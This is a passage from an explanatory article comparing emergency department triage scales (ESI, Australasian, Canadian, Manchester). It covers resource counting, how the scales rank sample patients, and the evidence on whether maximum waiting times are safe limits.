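| Intravenous fluids | An intravenous line with no fluids running |
| Drugs given into a vein or muscle, or by nebuliser | Drugs by mouth, tetanus injections, repeat prescriptions |
| Consultation with a specialist | Phone call to the patient's own doctor |
| Simple procedure, such as stitching a cut (one resource) | Simple wound care, such as a dressing |
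| Complex procedure, such as one under sedation (two resources) | |

The nurse counts types of resource, regardless of the number of items within each type. A blood count and a test of blood salts make one resource, because both are laboratory tests. A blood test and a urine test also make one, as do X-rays of the chest and abdomen. A blood test and a chest X-ray make two, as do X-rays of the neck and a CT scan of the head.

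A healthy three-year-old with earache needs an examination and a prescription, neither of which counts as a resource, so the child is level 5. A healthy young woman who has pain when passing urine may need three urine tests, but they count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, so she is level 4. A 22-year-old man who has had pain in the lower right of his abdomen since the morning will probably need blood tests, fluids, a CT scan and perhaps a surgeon's opinion, so he is level 3.

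If $r$ is the number of resources the nurse expects, a stable patient's level before the check of vital signs is

$$L = 5 - \min(r, 2).$$

The nurse stops counting at two, so a patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray gets the same level as one who needs five kinds of test and two specialists. Up to that limit, resources add up, unlike findings on the other three scales. Someone with a cut that needs only stitches is level 4, but if they also need an X-ray to look for glass, they are level 3, though they are not in danger in either case.

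The items that do not count add little to the length of the visit or, like the physical examination, are part of everyone's care. Some, such as fitting a splint, can still be a lot of work. But if splints counted, every sprained ankle that needed an X-ray and a splint would be level 3, alongside the man who may have appendicitis. The count roughly measures how complicated a case is, but it is a poor measure of how much work the case gives the nurses.

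#### The check of vital signs

Decision point D checks vital signs to avoid mistaking a sick patient for a stable one. For adults, the limits are a pulse above 100 beats a minute, more than 20 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation below 92%. Children have higher limits for pulse and breathing, up to 190 beats and 60 breaths a minute in the first month of life.

When a patient's vital signs cross a limit, the nurse must reconsider the patient's level, and the decision depends on the patient's overall condition. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of a 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. The tests she is expected to need would put her at level 3, but her pulse is 120, her breathing is fast and her blood pressure is low. She may be bleeding from a pregnancy outside the womb, so the nurse moves her to level 2. A 34-year-old woman with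 abdominal pain, vomiting and a pulse of 102 stays at level 3 because her other vital signs are normal. Nurses must also allow for drugs such as beta blockers, which can keep the pulse slow in a seriously ill patient.

### Why expected work separates only stable patients

Wuerz and Eitel, who designed the index, thought that triage should begin by establishing who needs to be seen first. But severity does little to separate the large group of patients who are in no evident danger. According to the Agency, the designers also wanted to send each patient promptly to the part of the department equipped for that patient's needs. Patients at levels 4 and 5 can often go to a fast-track area, where nurse practitioners or physician assistants treat simple problems, which leaves beds in the main department for others. *NHAMCS Validation of Emergency Severity Index*, a study named after an American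 survey of hospital visits, describes this as the usual arrangement, with resuscitation and high-acuity rooms for levels 1 and 2.

If the resource count came first, a patient with anaphylaxis, who may need little more than an injection and observation, could rank below a stable patient who needs a scan. Because the count is the third step, it can never lower the priority of a patient whom the nurse has recognised as being in danger.

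Early studies of the index found that patients who need two or more resources are more often admitted to hospital and more often die. This partly explains why level 3 comes ahead of level 4. Sending patients to the right area does not explain that order by itself. For the man who may have appendicitis, the expected need for tests is also a sign of possible danger, but the patient with glass in a cut gets the same level even though the expected resources are not a sign of danger.

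The level therefore mostly reflects how much danger the patient is in between levels 1, 2 and 3, and how many resources the patient is expected to need between levels 3, 4 and 5. *Emergency Department Triage* (2024), a joint policy of the American College of Emergency Physicians and the Emergency Nurses Association, defines triage as establishing "the order and/or location" in which a clinician should see the patient. The Manchester group separated order from location, treating order as priority and location as management.

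Combining severity and resource need in one scale causes little trouble when each treatment area has its own staff. The combination matters more when one doctor serves everyone, because a level 5 patient may need only five minutes. Some departments examine such patients quickly even when every bed is full, ahead of level 3 patients who have waited longer. Queueing theory offers some support for taking short cases early, but doing so departs from the order of the levels.

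Nurses can also use their judgment to decide which patients within a level go first. In the Agency's example, an elderly patient who may have broken a hip comes in by car with family, in pain but not meeting the criteria for level 2. The nurse would record level 3 and probably give the patient a bed before the other level 3 patients. The Emergency Nurses Association warns managers against averaging the levels, because they are ranked but not evenly spaced.

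### A scale without waiting times

No level of the index has a maximum waiting time, yet the Agency's handbook called a triage level "a proxy measure of how long an individual patient can safely wait". The current edition describes the index in terms of the patient's stability and risk of deterioration, which better suits a scale without time limits.

Level 2 patients should see a doctor "as soon as possible", and the Agency left each hospital to decide what that means. Two hospitals can therefore give the same patient the same level but very different waits without breaking the index's rules. An American hospital cannot report the share of its patients seen on time for their level, as Australian hospitals do, unless someone adds time limits from outside the index. The federal survey of emergency visits has used its own five classes, from immediate care to a wait of 2 to 24 hours, but according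 to the Agency nobody had validated them.

Time limits in American emergency departments usually depend on the suspected condition. A patient with chest pain should have an electrocardiogram within ten minutes of arrival, and hospitals have targets for scanning patients with signs of stroke. These limits have an advantage over a single limit for a whole level because they apply to the step that is urgent for that patient. Bullard and colleagues reached a similar arrangement for chest pain within the Canadian scale. Some hospitals have nevertheless set time limits by level. At one, the psychiatric service had 30 minutes to see patients at levels 2 and 3, and an hour for levels 4 and 5.

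Because the index sets no waiting times, it also gives little help when several patients share a level. A nurse with many level 2 patients and no free rooms must rank them again by their risk of deteriorating. The Agency would place a patient with chest pain ahead of one with a kidney stone.

Level 3 patients are the most exposed to delay because they are not sick enough to go straight in and are often too complicated for the fast track. *A flexible simulation platform to quantify and manage emergency department crowding* (2014) describes a computer model of American departments in which level 3 patients at the academic hospital stayed more than six hours on average. They waited longer for a bed because of their low priority, and stayed longer after seeing a doctor because of the range of their problems. The figure comes from a simulation and covers the whole stay, so it does not show that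 anyone waited dangerously long. A time limit would not have created more beds, but it would have given the hospital a target it was accountable for.

### When nurses rate the department

Until 2023, nurses decided at decision point B whether a patient shouldn't wait. They also learned to ask themselves whether they would give the patient their last open bed. The notes to version 4 define a high-risk situation as a patient "you would put in your last open bed" (ESI Triage Research Team, 2004). The Emergency Nurses Association kept the heading "Should the Patient Wait?" in the edition before version 5.

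Version 5 removed two questions from decision point B. The association's preface does not name them, but the new text omits the "shouldn't wait" and "last open bed" questions. According to the preface, nurses in crowded departments had tended to assign levels by capacity and free beds instead of by the patient's physical state.

The last-bed question is a thought experiment that makes the nurse weigh this patient against whoever might come in next. A nurse in a full department can easily take it literally and choose level 3 because no bed is open and the patient will have to wait. The preface separates a patient's level from the actual wait by saying that some level 2 patients will have to wait although they should not. The Agency had already warned in 2012 that nurses hesitate to assign level 2 when the department is crowded, so the test's misuse was well known when the association reworded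 it.

Some of the evidence for this misuse comes from *Triaging the emergency department, not the patient*, a study by Lisa Wolf and colleagues. According to *A Deeper Exploration of How ED Nurses Triage* (2018), a news article about the study, the researchers held focus groups with 26 emergency nurses. The nurses described "quick look" triage, in which they chose a level without measuring vital signs, and ways of manipulating levels to fix problems with patient flow. An observational study that Wolf published in 2010 found that nurses based levels on how many patients were in the department and which clinicians were on shift.

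Focus groups with 26 volunteers can show that a practice exists and how nurses explain it, but not how common it is. Wolf also directs nursing research at the association and contributed to the fifth edition, so the study and the revision are not independent. In *Triage emergency nurse decision-making*, Reay, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues (2020) report a related finding from their own focus groups. Nurses had to negotiate competing demands from the wider system, and administrators' efforts to keep patients moving did not always fit the way nurses triaged.

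*Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage using the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale* found no association in patient records between the number of patients arriving per hour and the accuracy of triage. It also cites earlier work in which crowding lengthened the wait for triage without changing where patients went afterwards. This is a fair challenge to the idea that crowding always distorts ratings, but not a decisive one, because the Korean nurses used a different scale, hourly arrivals are a poor guide to free beds, and records do not show how a nurse reached a decision.

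Rating a level 2 patient as level 3 can be harmful, because it moves the patient from the part of the index that ranks by danger to the part that ranks by expected resource use. *Root Out Under-triage in the ED* describes a study of patients whom an emergency department sent to intensive care. Of these patients, 58.7% spent more than four hours in the department before transfer, compared with 19 of the 25 (76%) whom nurses had rated level 3. The first triage level was the strongest factor in transfer time. However, some of the 25 may have looked well on arrival, and illness that is hard to see would delay transfer whatever level the nurse chose.

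The new wording no longer prompts nurses to think about beds, but other pressures on their choice of level remain. The association calls it dangerous, "but not uncommon", for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is short of staff or space. It also tells nurses not to use levels to manipulate the department's figures for time to an electrocardiogram or scan. Murray and colleagues saw Canadian nurses choose levels to suit achievable waiting times, so the problem also arises on scales with time limits. The association has since made only editorial corrections to the fifth edition, according to its *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025).

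### Does the count depend on the hospital?

Unlike a patient's pulse, the tests a doctor orders may depend on the hospital. If one department orders more tests than another for the same complaint, the same patient could get a different triage level in each, which would undermine a standard scale.

The Emergency Nurses Association replies that a patient should need the same general resources in any emergency department, whether urban or rural, teaching or not. Nurses should predict what the usual standard of care requires and, the Agency added, disregard the habits of the doctor on duty. Yet the Agency also told them to go by routine practice in their own department, so predictions can still differ between departments. The association likewise goes by local practice for sore throats. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 where the hospital routinely takes a throat culture and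 level 5 where it treats on the examination alone.

The count separates patients only into those who need no resources, one, or two or more, so most differences in practice between hospitals or doctors don't affect it. A pregnancy test counts if the hospital sends it to the laboratory and not if staff do it at the bedside, but patients who need one usually need other resources too. A patient whose doctor orders four types of test is in the same group as one whose doctor orders two.

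The difference between needing no resources and needing one matters least, since many hospitals send levels 4 and 5 to the same fast track. The difference between one and two often decides whether a patient goes to the main department. If a hospital starts doing its blood tests at the bedside, where they don't count as a resource, a patient who needs a blood test and an X-ray drops from level 3 to level 4 and loses priority, with no change in their condition.

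Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, cite evidence that the triage level itself influences how many resources physicians use. A doctor who sees "level 3" on the chart may order a scan that they would not have ordered for the same patient at "level 4". A nurse's prediction of two resources can therefore come true partly because the nurse made it, so a close match between predicted and actual use is weaker evidence that the nurse judged the patient correctly.

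## Which patients do the four scales rank differently?

Six adult patients show where the choice of criterion changes someone's place in the queue. The comparison assumes that the abdominal pain and the ankle pain are both moderate and began today. It also assumes that the crash patient got out of the car unaided, has normal vital signs, and will probably have neck X-rays and a head CT scan. Each cell gives the level and, where the scale has one, the maximum waiting time.

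| Patient | Australasian | Canadian | Manchester | Emergency Severity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 1 or 2, by signs (0 or 10 min) | 1 or 2, by signs (0 or 15 min) | 1 or 2, by signs (0 or 10 min) | 1 |
| Suspected heart attack, stable | 2 (10 min) | 2 (15 min) | 2 (10 min) | 2 |
| High-speed crash, stable | 3 (30 min) | 2 (15 min) | 2 (10 min) | 3 |
| Abdominal pain, stable, needs blood tests and a scan | 3 or 4 (30 or 60 min) | 3 (30 min) | 3 (60 min) | 3 |
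| Sprained ankle, needs one X-ray | 4 (60 min) | 4 (60 min) | 3 (60 min) | 4 |
| Repeat prescription, no symptoms | 5 (120 min) | probably 5 (120 min) | probably 5 (240 min) | 5 |

The Australasian levels follow the descriptors in the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Australasian Triage Scale*. These descriptors are "indicative only", so a nurse may depart from them. The Canadian levels combine the 2004 modifiers with the 2016 revision. The Manchester levels come from the charts in the 2006 manual, and later editions may differ.

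On these assumptions, no two scales rank any pair of patients in opposite orders. Their cutoffs between levels differ, so two patients who share a level on one scale may be a level apart on another. The order changes only when the patients' pain changes.

### Immediate danger

A patient in anaphylactic shock is level 1 on all four scales, but nurses reach that level in two ways. On the Emergency Severity Index, the nurse considers which treatment the patient needs now, and the Emergency Nurses Association lists anaphylaxis itself as an example of level 1. On the other three scales, the nurse looks for signs that the airway, breathing or circulation is failing.

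These methods can give different answers earlier in the reaction. Suppose a wasp sting has made a patient's face and tongue swell, but the patient is breathing well and has normal blood pressure. An American nurse who recognises anaphylaxis assigns level 1. On the Manchester allergy chart, a swollen face or tongue is orange, and red requires a compromised airway, inadequate breathing, shock or stridor (noisy breathing through a narrowed airway). In Australia, even severe stridor with distress is category 2, and category 1 is for an airway at immediate risk, extreme difficulty in breathing or very low blood pressure. The difference is at most ten or fifteen minutes on paper, but the patient needs adrenaline at once, so the American rule works better here. However, it depends on the nurse recognising anaphylaxis, whereas a nurse can identify the signs on the other scales without knowing the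 cause.

All four scales put a stable patient with a suspected heart attack at level 2. Mackway-Jones and colleagues say they deliberately rank conditions such as heart attack highly in their charts because early treatment can help. The Emergency Nurses Association puts patients with an abnormal electrocardiogram at level 2.

This agreement depends on the nurse suspecting a heart problem. The Manchester discriminator describes a heavy or gripping pain in the centre of the chest, but some patients having a heart attack feel only tired, sick or weak, and Bullard and colleagues note that older patients are more likely to have no chest pain. If a patient has felt tired and sick for two days and the nurse uses the Manchester chart for unwell adults, the patient will probably be rated green, with a two-hour limit. An American nurse who also missed the danger but expected the patient to need an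 electrocardiogram and blood tests would assign level 3. Counting expected tests can therefore protect a patient whose danger the nurse has not recognised.

### High risk and high acuity

The scales disagree more about the crash patient than about any other patient in the table. The Australasian descriptors put trauma with a high-risk history and no other high-risk features in category 3. On the Canadian scale, a dangerous mechanism of injury is enough for level 2. The American handbook assigns level 2 to people who were thrown from the vehicle or had to be cut free, but it does not list speed alone. This patient therefore goes on to the resource count, where needing neck X-rays and a head scan results in level 3. With one X-ray and no scan, the same patient would be level 4, unless the nurse judged the situation high-risk.

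On the Manchester scale, a patient's level depends on which chart the nurse chooses. The major trauma chart rates a road accident at more than 40 miles an hour as orange, which has a waiting limit of 10 minutes. The neck pain chart does not mention speed and rates a direct injury to the neck as yellow, which has a limit of 60 minutes. A driver with a moderately sore neck after a collision at 50 miles an hour could therefore be given either limit, although the Manchester group wrote its charts so that the choice between them should matter little. Mackway-Jones and colleagues concede that major trauma is "a strange presentation", because it reflects the carers' judgement of the injury.

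Bullard and colleagues describe the stable crash patient as "high risk rather than high acuity", so lower-level patients in more distress may go first. Risk here means the chance that something dangerous is hidden, while acuity is closer to how much the patient needs a doctor now.

A patient who may have a hidden injury has a strong claim on a place where staff can see them, and a weaker claim on the next free doctor. Suppose the injury is present with probability $p$, and leaving it untreated for $t$ minutes after it starts to cause trouble does harm $H(t)$. If nobody is watching, the trouble could start early in a wait of $W$ minutes, and the expected harm could be as much as $p\,H(W)$. If a nurse is watching and can bring a doctor within $d$ minutes of the first sign of trouble, the expected harm is about $p\,H(d)$. Observation leaves $p$ unchanged but reduces the expected harm by shortening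 the delay before treatment.

A dislocated shoulder is the opposite case. Bullard and colleagues put dislocations at level 3 and say that delay may not lead to a bad outcome. A doctor could reasonably treat the shoulder before examining the crash patient to relieve the pain, even though the crash patient has the more urgent level.

This argument assumes that the injury will become apparent in time. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that trauma patients over 55 may have poor blood flow to their tissues while their vital signs remain normal, so watching protects them less. Watching also does little for a patient with a suspected heart attack, because a blocked artery can damage the heart while the patient looks no worse. That patient needs an electrocardiogram to find out whether the danger is real. Both the injured patient and the patient with a suspected heart attack are high-risk patients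 at Canadian level 2, but the first mainly needs observation and the second needs a test.

If nurses watch a crash patient closely for 40 minutes, the wait exceeds the Canadian scale's 15-minute target, even though the staff followed the Canadian group's advice. The target for Australasian category 3 is closer to the wait that this patient can probably tolerate, but staff cannot tell from the category number alone that they should keep the patient in sight.

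### Pain or expected tests

The patient with abdominal pain and the patient with the sprained ankle each get similar levels on all four scales. On the three scales with waiting times, the level depends mainly on pain and signs of danger, but on the Emergency Severity Index it depends on the tests the patient needs. The abdominal pain is level 3 on that index because blood tests and a scan count as two resources, and the ankle is level 4 because an X-ray counts as one.

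The Australasian category for the abdominal pain requires judgement, because moderately severe pain or an age over 65 means category 3, while "non-specific abdominal pain" means category 4. On the 2004 Canadian pain grid, moderate, recent pain is level 3 in the abdomen and level 4 in an ankle. On the Manchester charts, moderate pain is yellow anywhere in the body. However, the scales define "moderate" differently. Manchester's definition is "bearable but intense", which an Australian nurse might call moderately severe.

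Now suppose that the abdominal pain is mild and the ankle pain is unbearable, while the expected tests stay the same.

| Patient | Australasian | Canadian | Manchester | Emergency Severity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild abdominal pain, needs blood tests and a scan | 4 (60 min) | 4 (60 min) | 4 (120 min) | 3 |
| Unbearable ankle pain, needs one X-ray | 2 (10 min) | 3 (30 min) | 2 (10 min) | 4 |

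The three scales with waiting times now rank the ankle patient first, while the index ranks the abdominal patient first, because their criteria conflict. The ankle patient is suffering now, and urgency includes the need to relieve suffering. The abdominal patient is comfortable but may have a dangerous condition that nobody has found. Bullard and colleagues point out that older patients who need abdominal surgery often report only mild pain, so the pain score may badly understate the danger.

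Whether the ankle patient should be seen first depends a lot on whether a nurse can relieve the pain without a doctor. The American instruction is to treat the ankle pain at triage and then let the patient wait. Once the pain is under control, the patient has little claim to be seen before someone with an unexplained abdominal illness. Where nurses cannot give painkillers, the patient would wait in severe pain, so the case for seeing them first is much stronger. Mackway-Jones and colleagues also describe painkillers at triage as a benefit to patients, but warn that doing more at triage can delay people still waiting to see the nurse.

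The form of the painkiller can also affect the level on the American scale, because an injection counts as a resource and a tablet does not. If the nurse expects an ankle patient to need an X-ray and an injection, the patient is level 3, the same as the abdominal patient, though the injury is no more dangerous.

The levels may also determine where patients go. The Manchester manual includes a plan that matches its 50 charts and five priorities to treatment areas, assuming that a hospital has a full range of emergency services. The plan sends an adult with green abdominal pain to a primary care centre and a patient with an orange limb problem to the resuscitation area. An American hospital with a fast track would probably do nearly the reverse, keeping the abdominal patient in the main department and sending the limb patient to the fast track. These two patients show why Mackway-Jones and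 colleagues warn that any use of their scale beyond setting priorities "must be proved rather than assumed".

The scales also differ for reasons other than pain and tests. A woman with moderate abdominal pain who may be pregnant could have a pregnancy outside the womb. If the nurse suspects this, the woman is level 2 on the Australasian scale and the American index, even if she is stable. On the 2006 Manchester chart, possible pregnancy is yellow, and so is pain at the tip of the shoulder, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. Both the Australasian and Manchester groups rank patients by how long they can wait, but they judged the same danger differently, so her limit is 10 minutes on the Australasian scale and 60 on the Manchester scale.

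### A request for a prescription

A patient who only wants a repeat prescription ranks at or near the bottom of every scale. The Australasian descriptors place "prescriptions only" in category 5. The American handbook assigns level 5 to a 42-year-old who has lost an inhaler and has no symptoms, because the visit will use no resources.

The Manchester manual has no chart for this request, so the nurse must choose one that fits the underlying illness. With no pain and no new symptom, the patient should fall into the blue category. On the Canadian scale, level 5 is likely because normal vital signs and the absence of pain give the nurse no reason to raise the complaint's minimum level. But if the patient is over 80 and not obviously robust, the frailty modifier lets the nurse assign level 3, with the same 30-minute target as the patient with moderate abdominal pain.

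The criteria give the same ranking here because the patient is in no danger, can wait and needs little work. The choice of criterion matters most for patients at levels 3 and 4.

### The same number, different limits

Level 3 patients should be seen within 30 minutes on the Australian scale and 60 on the Manchester scale, so a 45-minute wait is late for an Australian category 3 patient but on time for a Manchester yellow patient. If two hospitals had identical waits, the one using the Manchester scale would therefore report more level 3 patients seen on time.

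A sprained ankle with moderate pain is level 4 on the Australasian and Canadian scales and level 3 on the Manchester scale, but the maximum wait is 60 minutes on all three.

The systematic review *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* lists waiting times for the Emergency Severity Index that the index does not set: 14 minutes at level 2, 60 minutes at level 3, 2 hours at level 4 and 24 hours at level 5. The 24-hour figure matches the lowest class in the American federal survey of emergency visits, so the review may have taken its times from there. A reader who relied on these times would conclude that level 3 patients have the same 60-minute limit under the index and the Manchester scale.

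### Comparing the scales on real patients

Worked examples show what the rules imply, but not how often the scales would rank real patients differently. To measure that, researchers need to rate the same patients on more than one scale. If they compare separate studies instead, a difference in results between two scales could come from the hospitals or the patients. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* counted 13 evaluations of the Canadian scale, 21 of the American index and 15 of the Manchester scale, from hospitals that differed in how many patients they saw and how many they admitted. Nine of the 13 Canadian evaluations concerned children, compared with four of the 21 American ones. Most of the studies of each scale also had a risk of bias in at least one respect.

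*Comparison the Emergency Severity Index and Manchester Triage System in Trauma Patients* describes a more direct test. Between 20 January and 20 March 2019, five trained nurses at a teaching hospital in Mashhad, Iran, triaged 915 trauma patients with the two scales. Using one hospital and one group of nurses avoids much of the problem with comparing separate studies. But the nurses already used the Emergency Severity Index every day, and the researchers retrained them on it before the study, so their greater familiarity with it could explain part of any difference.

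In the first table, the American index and the Manchester scale assign different levels to only two of the six patients (counting anaphylaxis as level 1), both of whom are injured. A sample of only trauma patients may therefore show more disagreement between the two scales than a sample from the whole emergency department would.

Any agreement figure also depends on what the researchers count as agreement. If the patient with anaphylaxis is in shock and the abdominal pain is category 3, the Australasian and Manchester scales assign the same level to four of the six patients, all except the crash and the ankle. They set the same time limit for three patients (the anaphylaxis, the suspected heart attack and the ankle), and they never reverse the order of any two patients. A study could therefore report 67%, 50% or nearly complete agreement from the same ratings. The order matters most to a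 department deciding whom to treat next, and a study that counts only matching level numbers does not measure it.

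## Are the maximum waiting times really safe limits?

A 30-minute limit can mean that patients start to come to harm after half an hour. It can also be a service standard, the longest the public should have to wait whether or not waiting does harm. Or it can simply put patients in order, with a 30-minute patient ahead of a 60-minute one.

Each meaning needs different support. To show that a limit marks the start of harm, researchers have to compare patients who waited less than the limit with similar patients who waited longer. A service standard needs only agreement about what is reasonable and affordable. A ranking needs evidence that patients at one level lose more by waiting than patients at the next level down. The exact minutes hardly matter for a ranking, because a department that always takes the more urgent level first would see patients in the same order if every limit were twice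 as long.

The scales mix these meanings, since the Australasian College for Emergency Medicine treats the category 5 limit as a service standard but the other four as clinical limits. The limits also differ too much between countries to be plain facts about illness. *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System* (Bienzeisler, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the German limits for yellow, green and blue patients as 30, 90 and 120 minutes. The 2006 British manual gave 60, 120 and 240 minutes for the same colours.

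Let $h(t)$ be the harm that a wait of $t$ minutes does to a patient. A limit $T$ is strictly safe if $h(t)$ stays close to zero up to $T$ and rises afterwards. Some conditions have no such limit. When a clot blocks an artery to the heart or brain, tissue starts to die early, so even a short wait does harm, whereas a mild sprain may be no worse after a day. $h(t)$ also differs between patients at the same level. Even if each patient had a sharp threshold, the average harm across the level would rise gradually because the thresholds differ, and a study of the whole level might find no jump at 30 minutes. The limit for a level is therefore partly a choice about how much risk to accept for its most vulnerable patients.

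### What the 2011 review found

Forero and Nugus looked for evidence behind the Australasian limits and performance thresholds. They searched Medline, Embase and other databases, mostly between July 2010 and April 2011, and left out commentaries, conference abstracts and papers not in English. Of 181 papers on this question, they judged about 30 relevant.

None of the papers validated the limits and thresholds directly. The strongest support the reviewers could offer for the limits was that triage categories relate indirectly to conditions in which time matters. Many of the papers examined related questions, such as whether two nurses would assign the same level or whether levels predict costs. Favourable results on those questions support the ranking but not the limits, because a scale could predict costs just as well if its limits were twice as long.

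Forero and Nugus also reported that outcomes generally differ little between categories 3 and 4, which make up most of an emergency department's work. This casts some doubt on whether one group can safely wait 30 minutes and the other 60. But a successful scale might also produce similar outcomes, if category 3 patients were in more danger and did equally well because doctors saw them sooner. One study in the review, by Doherty and colleagues, did find significant differences in deaths per visit between categories 2, 3 and 4.

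The reviewers concluded that the scale should describe urgency alone, and that hospitals need separate measures for severity, complexity, workload, staffing and quality of care. They also saw a case for separating the waiting limits from measures of a department's performance, because outcomes depend partly on how advanced an illness was before the patient arrived, which a department cannot control. Because validation studies are lacking, it is unclear whether the limits are too long, too short or about right.

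### The Canadian defence

When Canadian administrators asked for longer targets, Bullard and colleagues refused, saying that the times exist to put patients in the right order. That argument supports the five levels better than the specific number of minutes, since longer targets could have kept the same order.

They argue for short targets because a few patients at each level, including the lower ones, cannot wait, and the nurse cannot always identify them. Bullard and colleagues put admission rates at up to 10% for level 4 and 4% for level 5, and concluded that many of these patients need a careful work-up although they are stable by definition.

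A short limit protects such patients only if staff can keep to it. Where most level 3 patients wait longer than 30 minutes, a nurse can't learn much about who is in danger from seeing who is overdue. Bullard and colleagues relied instead on experienced triage nurses and on safe procedures for particular complaints.

### Delay before assessment and delay before admission

Emergency department patients can wait at two points. Before assessment, the main danger is an illness that staff have not recognised. After assessment, patients who need admission may wait for a ward bed, and the danger is that they receive ward care late or depend on staff who are also looking after new arrivals. The triage limits apply only to the wait before assessment, but much of the research on waiting and death measures the wait for a bed or the whole stay.

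In *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) studied 6.7 million people who attended major emergency departments in England from March 2021 and left them alive. It adjusted for age, existing illness, main complaint and many social factors. Compared with patients who stayed two hours, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.1 times as high after three hours, 1.6 times after six and 2.1 times after twelve.

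The absolute risk of death depended heavily on age. At two hours, 0.02% of 20-year-olds and 0.8% of 80-year-olds died within 30 days. At twelve hours, the odds for a 20-year-old were 4.6 times as high, but that is still only about one death in a thousand.

The analysis left out patients triaged as needing immediate care. The statisticians combined the other four levels because each gave similar results on its own. If the levels separated patients by how long they could safely wait, one might expect the risk to climb sooner at the more urgent levels. However, the similar results are only weak evidence against different limits for different levels, because the time measured includes tests and treatment, and the same odds ratio means more deaths where the starting risk is higher.

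Most evidence on waiting for a ward bed concerns long delays. The 2026 meta-analysis *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality* found no significant rise in hospital deaths for delays of up to six hours, but its estimates were higher for longer delays. Li, McLeod and colleagues (2026), in the Canadian position statement *Emergency department overcrowding*, cite a British analysis that found one additional death for every 72 patients who waited more than 8 to 12 hours for a bed. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimated that 16,644 deaths in England were linked to long emergency department waits in 2024, compared with 1,657 in 2015. These totals measure deaths caused by delay only to the extent that the link between waiting and dying is causal. They also concern waits of many hours, so they are of little use in deciding whether a patient should see a doctor within 30 or 60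 minutes.

The Ontario cohort study by Guttmann and others, published in the *BMJ* in June 2011, bears more directly on triage. It appeared after Forero and Nugus had done most of their searches. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer waits are associated with more deaths soon after patients leave the department for home. None of these patients was waiting for a ward bed. ONS found a stronger association between waiting and death for people who went home than for its patients as a whole. For those who went home, the odds of death were 2.8 times as high at twelve hours as at two.

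Even so, a long wait may be a sign of a crowded department as much as a cause of harm. According to Li and colleagues, patients who arrive when a department is crowded tend to do worse however long they wait. The ONS had no data on crowding and says it cannot be certain that longer stays cause more deaths.

### Why sicker patients distort the comparison

Triage makes the effect of waiting hard to measure because it puts the sickest patients first. Suppose a department sees 100 very ill patients within minutes, and 10 of them die. A further 100 patients, who have only minor problems, wait two hours, and one dies. A simple comparison would wrongly suggest that waiting saves lives.

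Two studies show this pattern. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, a study of Australian patients, those who moved from the emergency department to intensive care within four hours died more often than those who moved later, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the other recorded factors. In *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, a prospective cohort study, shorter stays were associated with more hospital deaths until the researchers corrected for abnormal vital signs on arrival.

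The same cohort study is one of the few to measure the delay that triage limits govern, the time between arrival and the first assessment by an emergency physician. This delay did not predict death in hospital (odds ratio 0.99, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.04), and correcting for vital signs barely changed the result. The waits in that department may have been harmless. But staff may also have picked out the patients who could not wait, using signs that the correction missed. In that case, the result would show that triage worked, without showing that the same patients could safely have waited longer.

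Bias can also exaggerate the harm of waiting. Patients with complicated illnesses may stay longer because they need scans and specialists, so some of the danger linked to long stays may come from the illness rather than the delay. Comparisons of the time to see a doctor therefore probably understate the harm of waiting, while comparisons of whole stays may overstate it. It would be unethical to settle the question by randomly assigning sick patients to long waits.

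*Surgeons’ prioritization of emergency abdominal surgery and its impact on postoperative outcomes* comes closer to testing the limits themselves. It compared patients operated on within the time for their triage level with patients who waited longer. Late surgery was associated with significantly more deaths within 30 days in two of about a dozen conditions: loss of blood supply to the bowel, and abscesses in the abdomen. Both results are plausible, but they rest on 84 and 50 patients, and testing a dozen conditions makes a chance finding more likely. They suggest that the harm of passing a limit depends on the condition, even among patients at the same triage level.

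### Stroke and heart attack

The case for a strict time limit is strongest where a treatment works less well the longer it is delayed. Clot-dissolving drugs help stroke patients only within a window of a few hours, and brain tissue keeps dying during that time. Bullard and colleagues recommend calling the stroke team immediately for stable patients still within this window, or sending them directly for a CT scan, to shorten the time between arrival and injection.

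This clock starts when the symptoms begin, but the triage clock starts when the patient arrives at the hospital. Two stroke patients in Australasian category 2 have the same ten-minute limit even if one arrives half an hour after the stroke and the other near the end of the treatment window. A wait that leaves the first patient enough time for treatment could leave the second too little.

The triage limit also ends too early, when a doctor first sees the patient. A stroke patient who sees a doctor after eight minutes has been seen on time, even if the scan isn't done for another hour and a half. For suspected heart attacks, Canadian and American guidance avoids this problem by setting a time limit for the electrocardiogram itself.

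Neither rule helps a patient whose condition the nurse doesn't recognise. Forero and Nugus describe a study by Atzema and colleagues in which half of the heart attack patients received a low triage level, which led to long delays in their electrocardiograms and in treatment to restore blood flow.

### How often departments meet the limits

AIHW reports that 67% of patients in Australian emergency departments were seen on time for their category in 2024–25, down from 71% in 2020–21. Among AIHW's hospital groups, the share was lowest in "public acute group A" (63%) and highest in "other hospitals" (89%). Half of all patients began care within 18 minutes, and 90% within 1 hour 58 minutes.

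The shortfall at category 2 is more worrying. AIHW's *Emergency department care* reports that 68% of these patients were seen on time, against a threshold of 80%. Ten years earlier, in 2014–15, the share was 79%, according to agency figures reported in The Senior's *Emergency department stats released*. Rolfe's *Western Australia’s hospital emergency wait times exposed in new report* says that only 29% of patients with a 30-minute limit in that state were seen within it in 2024–25, the worst result of any state.

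Nationally, 100% of Category 1 patients were recorded as seen on time, but that figure depends on how "immediate" is defined. AIHW's *Injury Emergency Department presentations* counts waits of up to two minutes as immediate and notes that the criteria vary between states. It also excludes patients who went home before being treated, so even a very long wait does not count as late if the patient leaves untreated.

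The on-time share also doesn't count delays after care has begun. The median wait to be seen was 20 minutes in 2021–22 and slightly shorter in 2024–25. But AIHW's *Time spent in emergency departments* puts the median length of a whole visit at 3 hours 48 minutes, about 47 minutes longer than in 2020–21.

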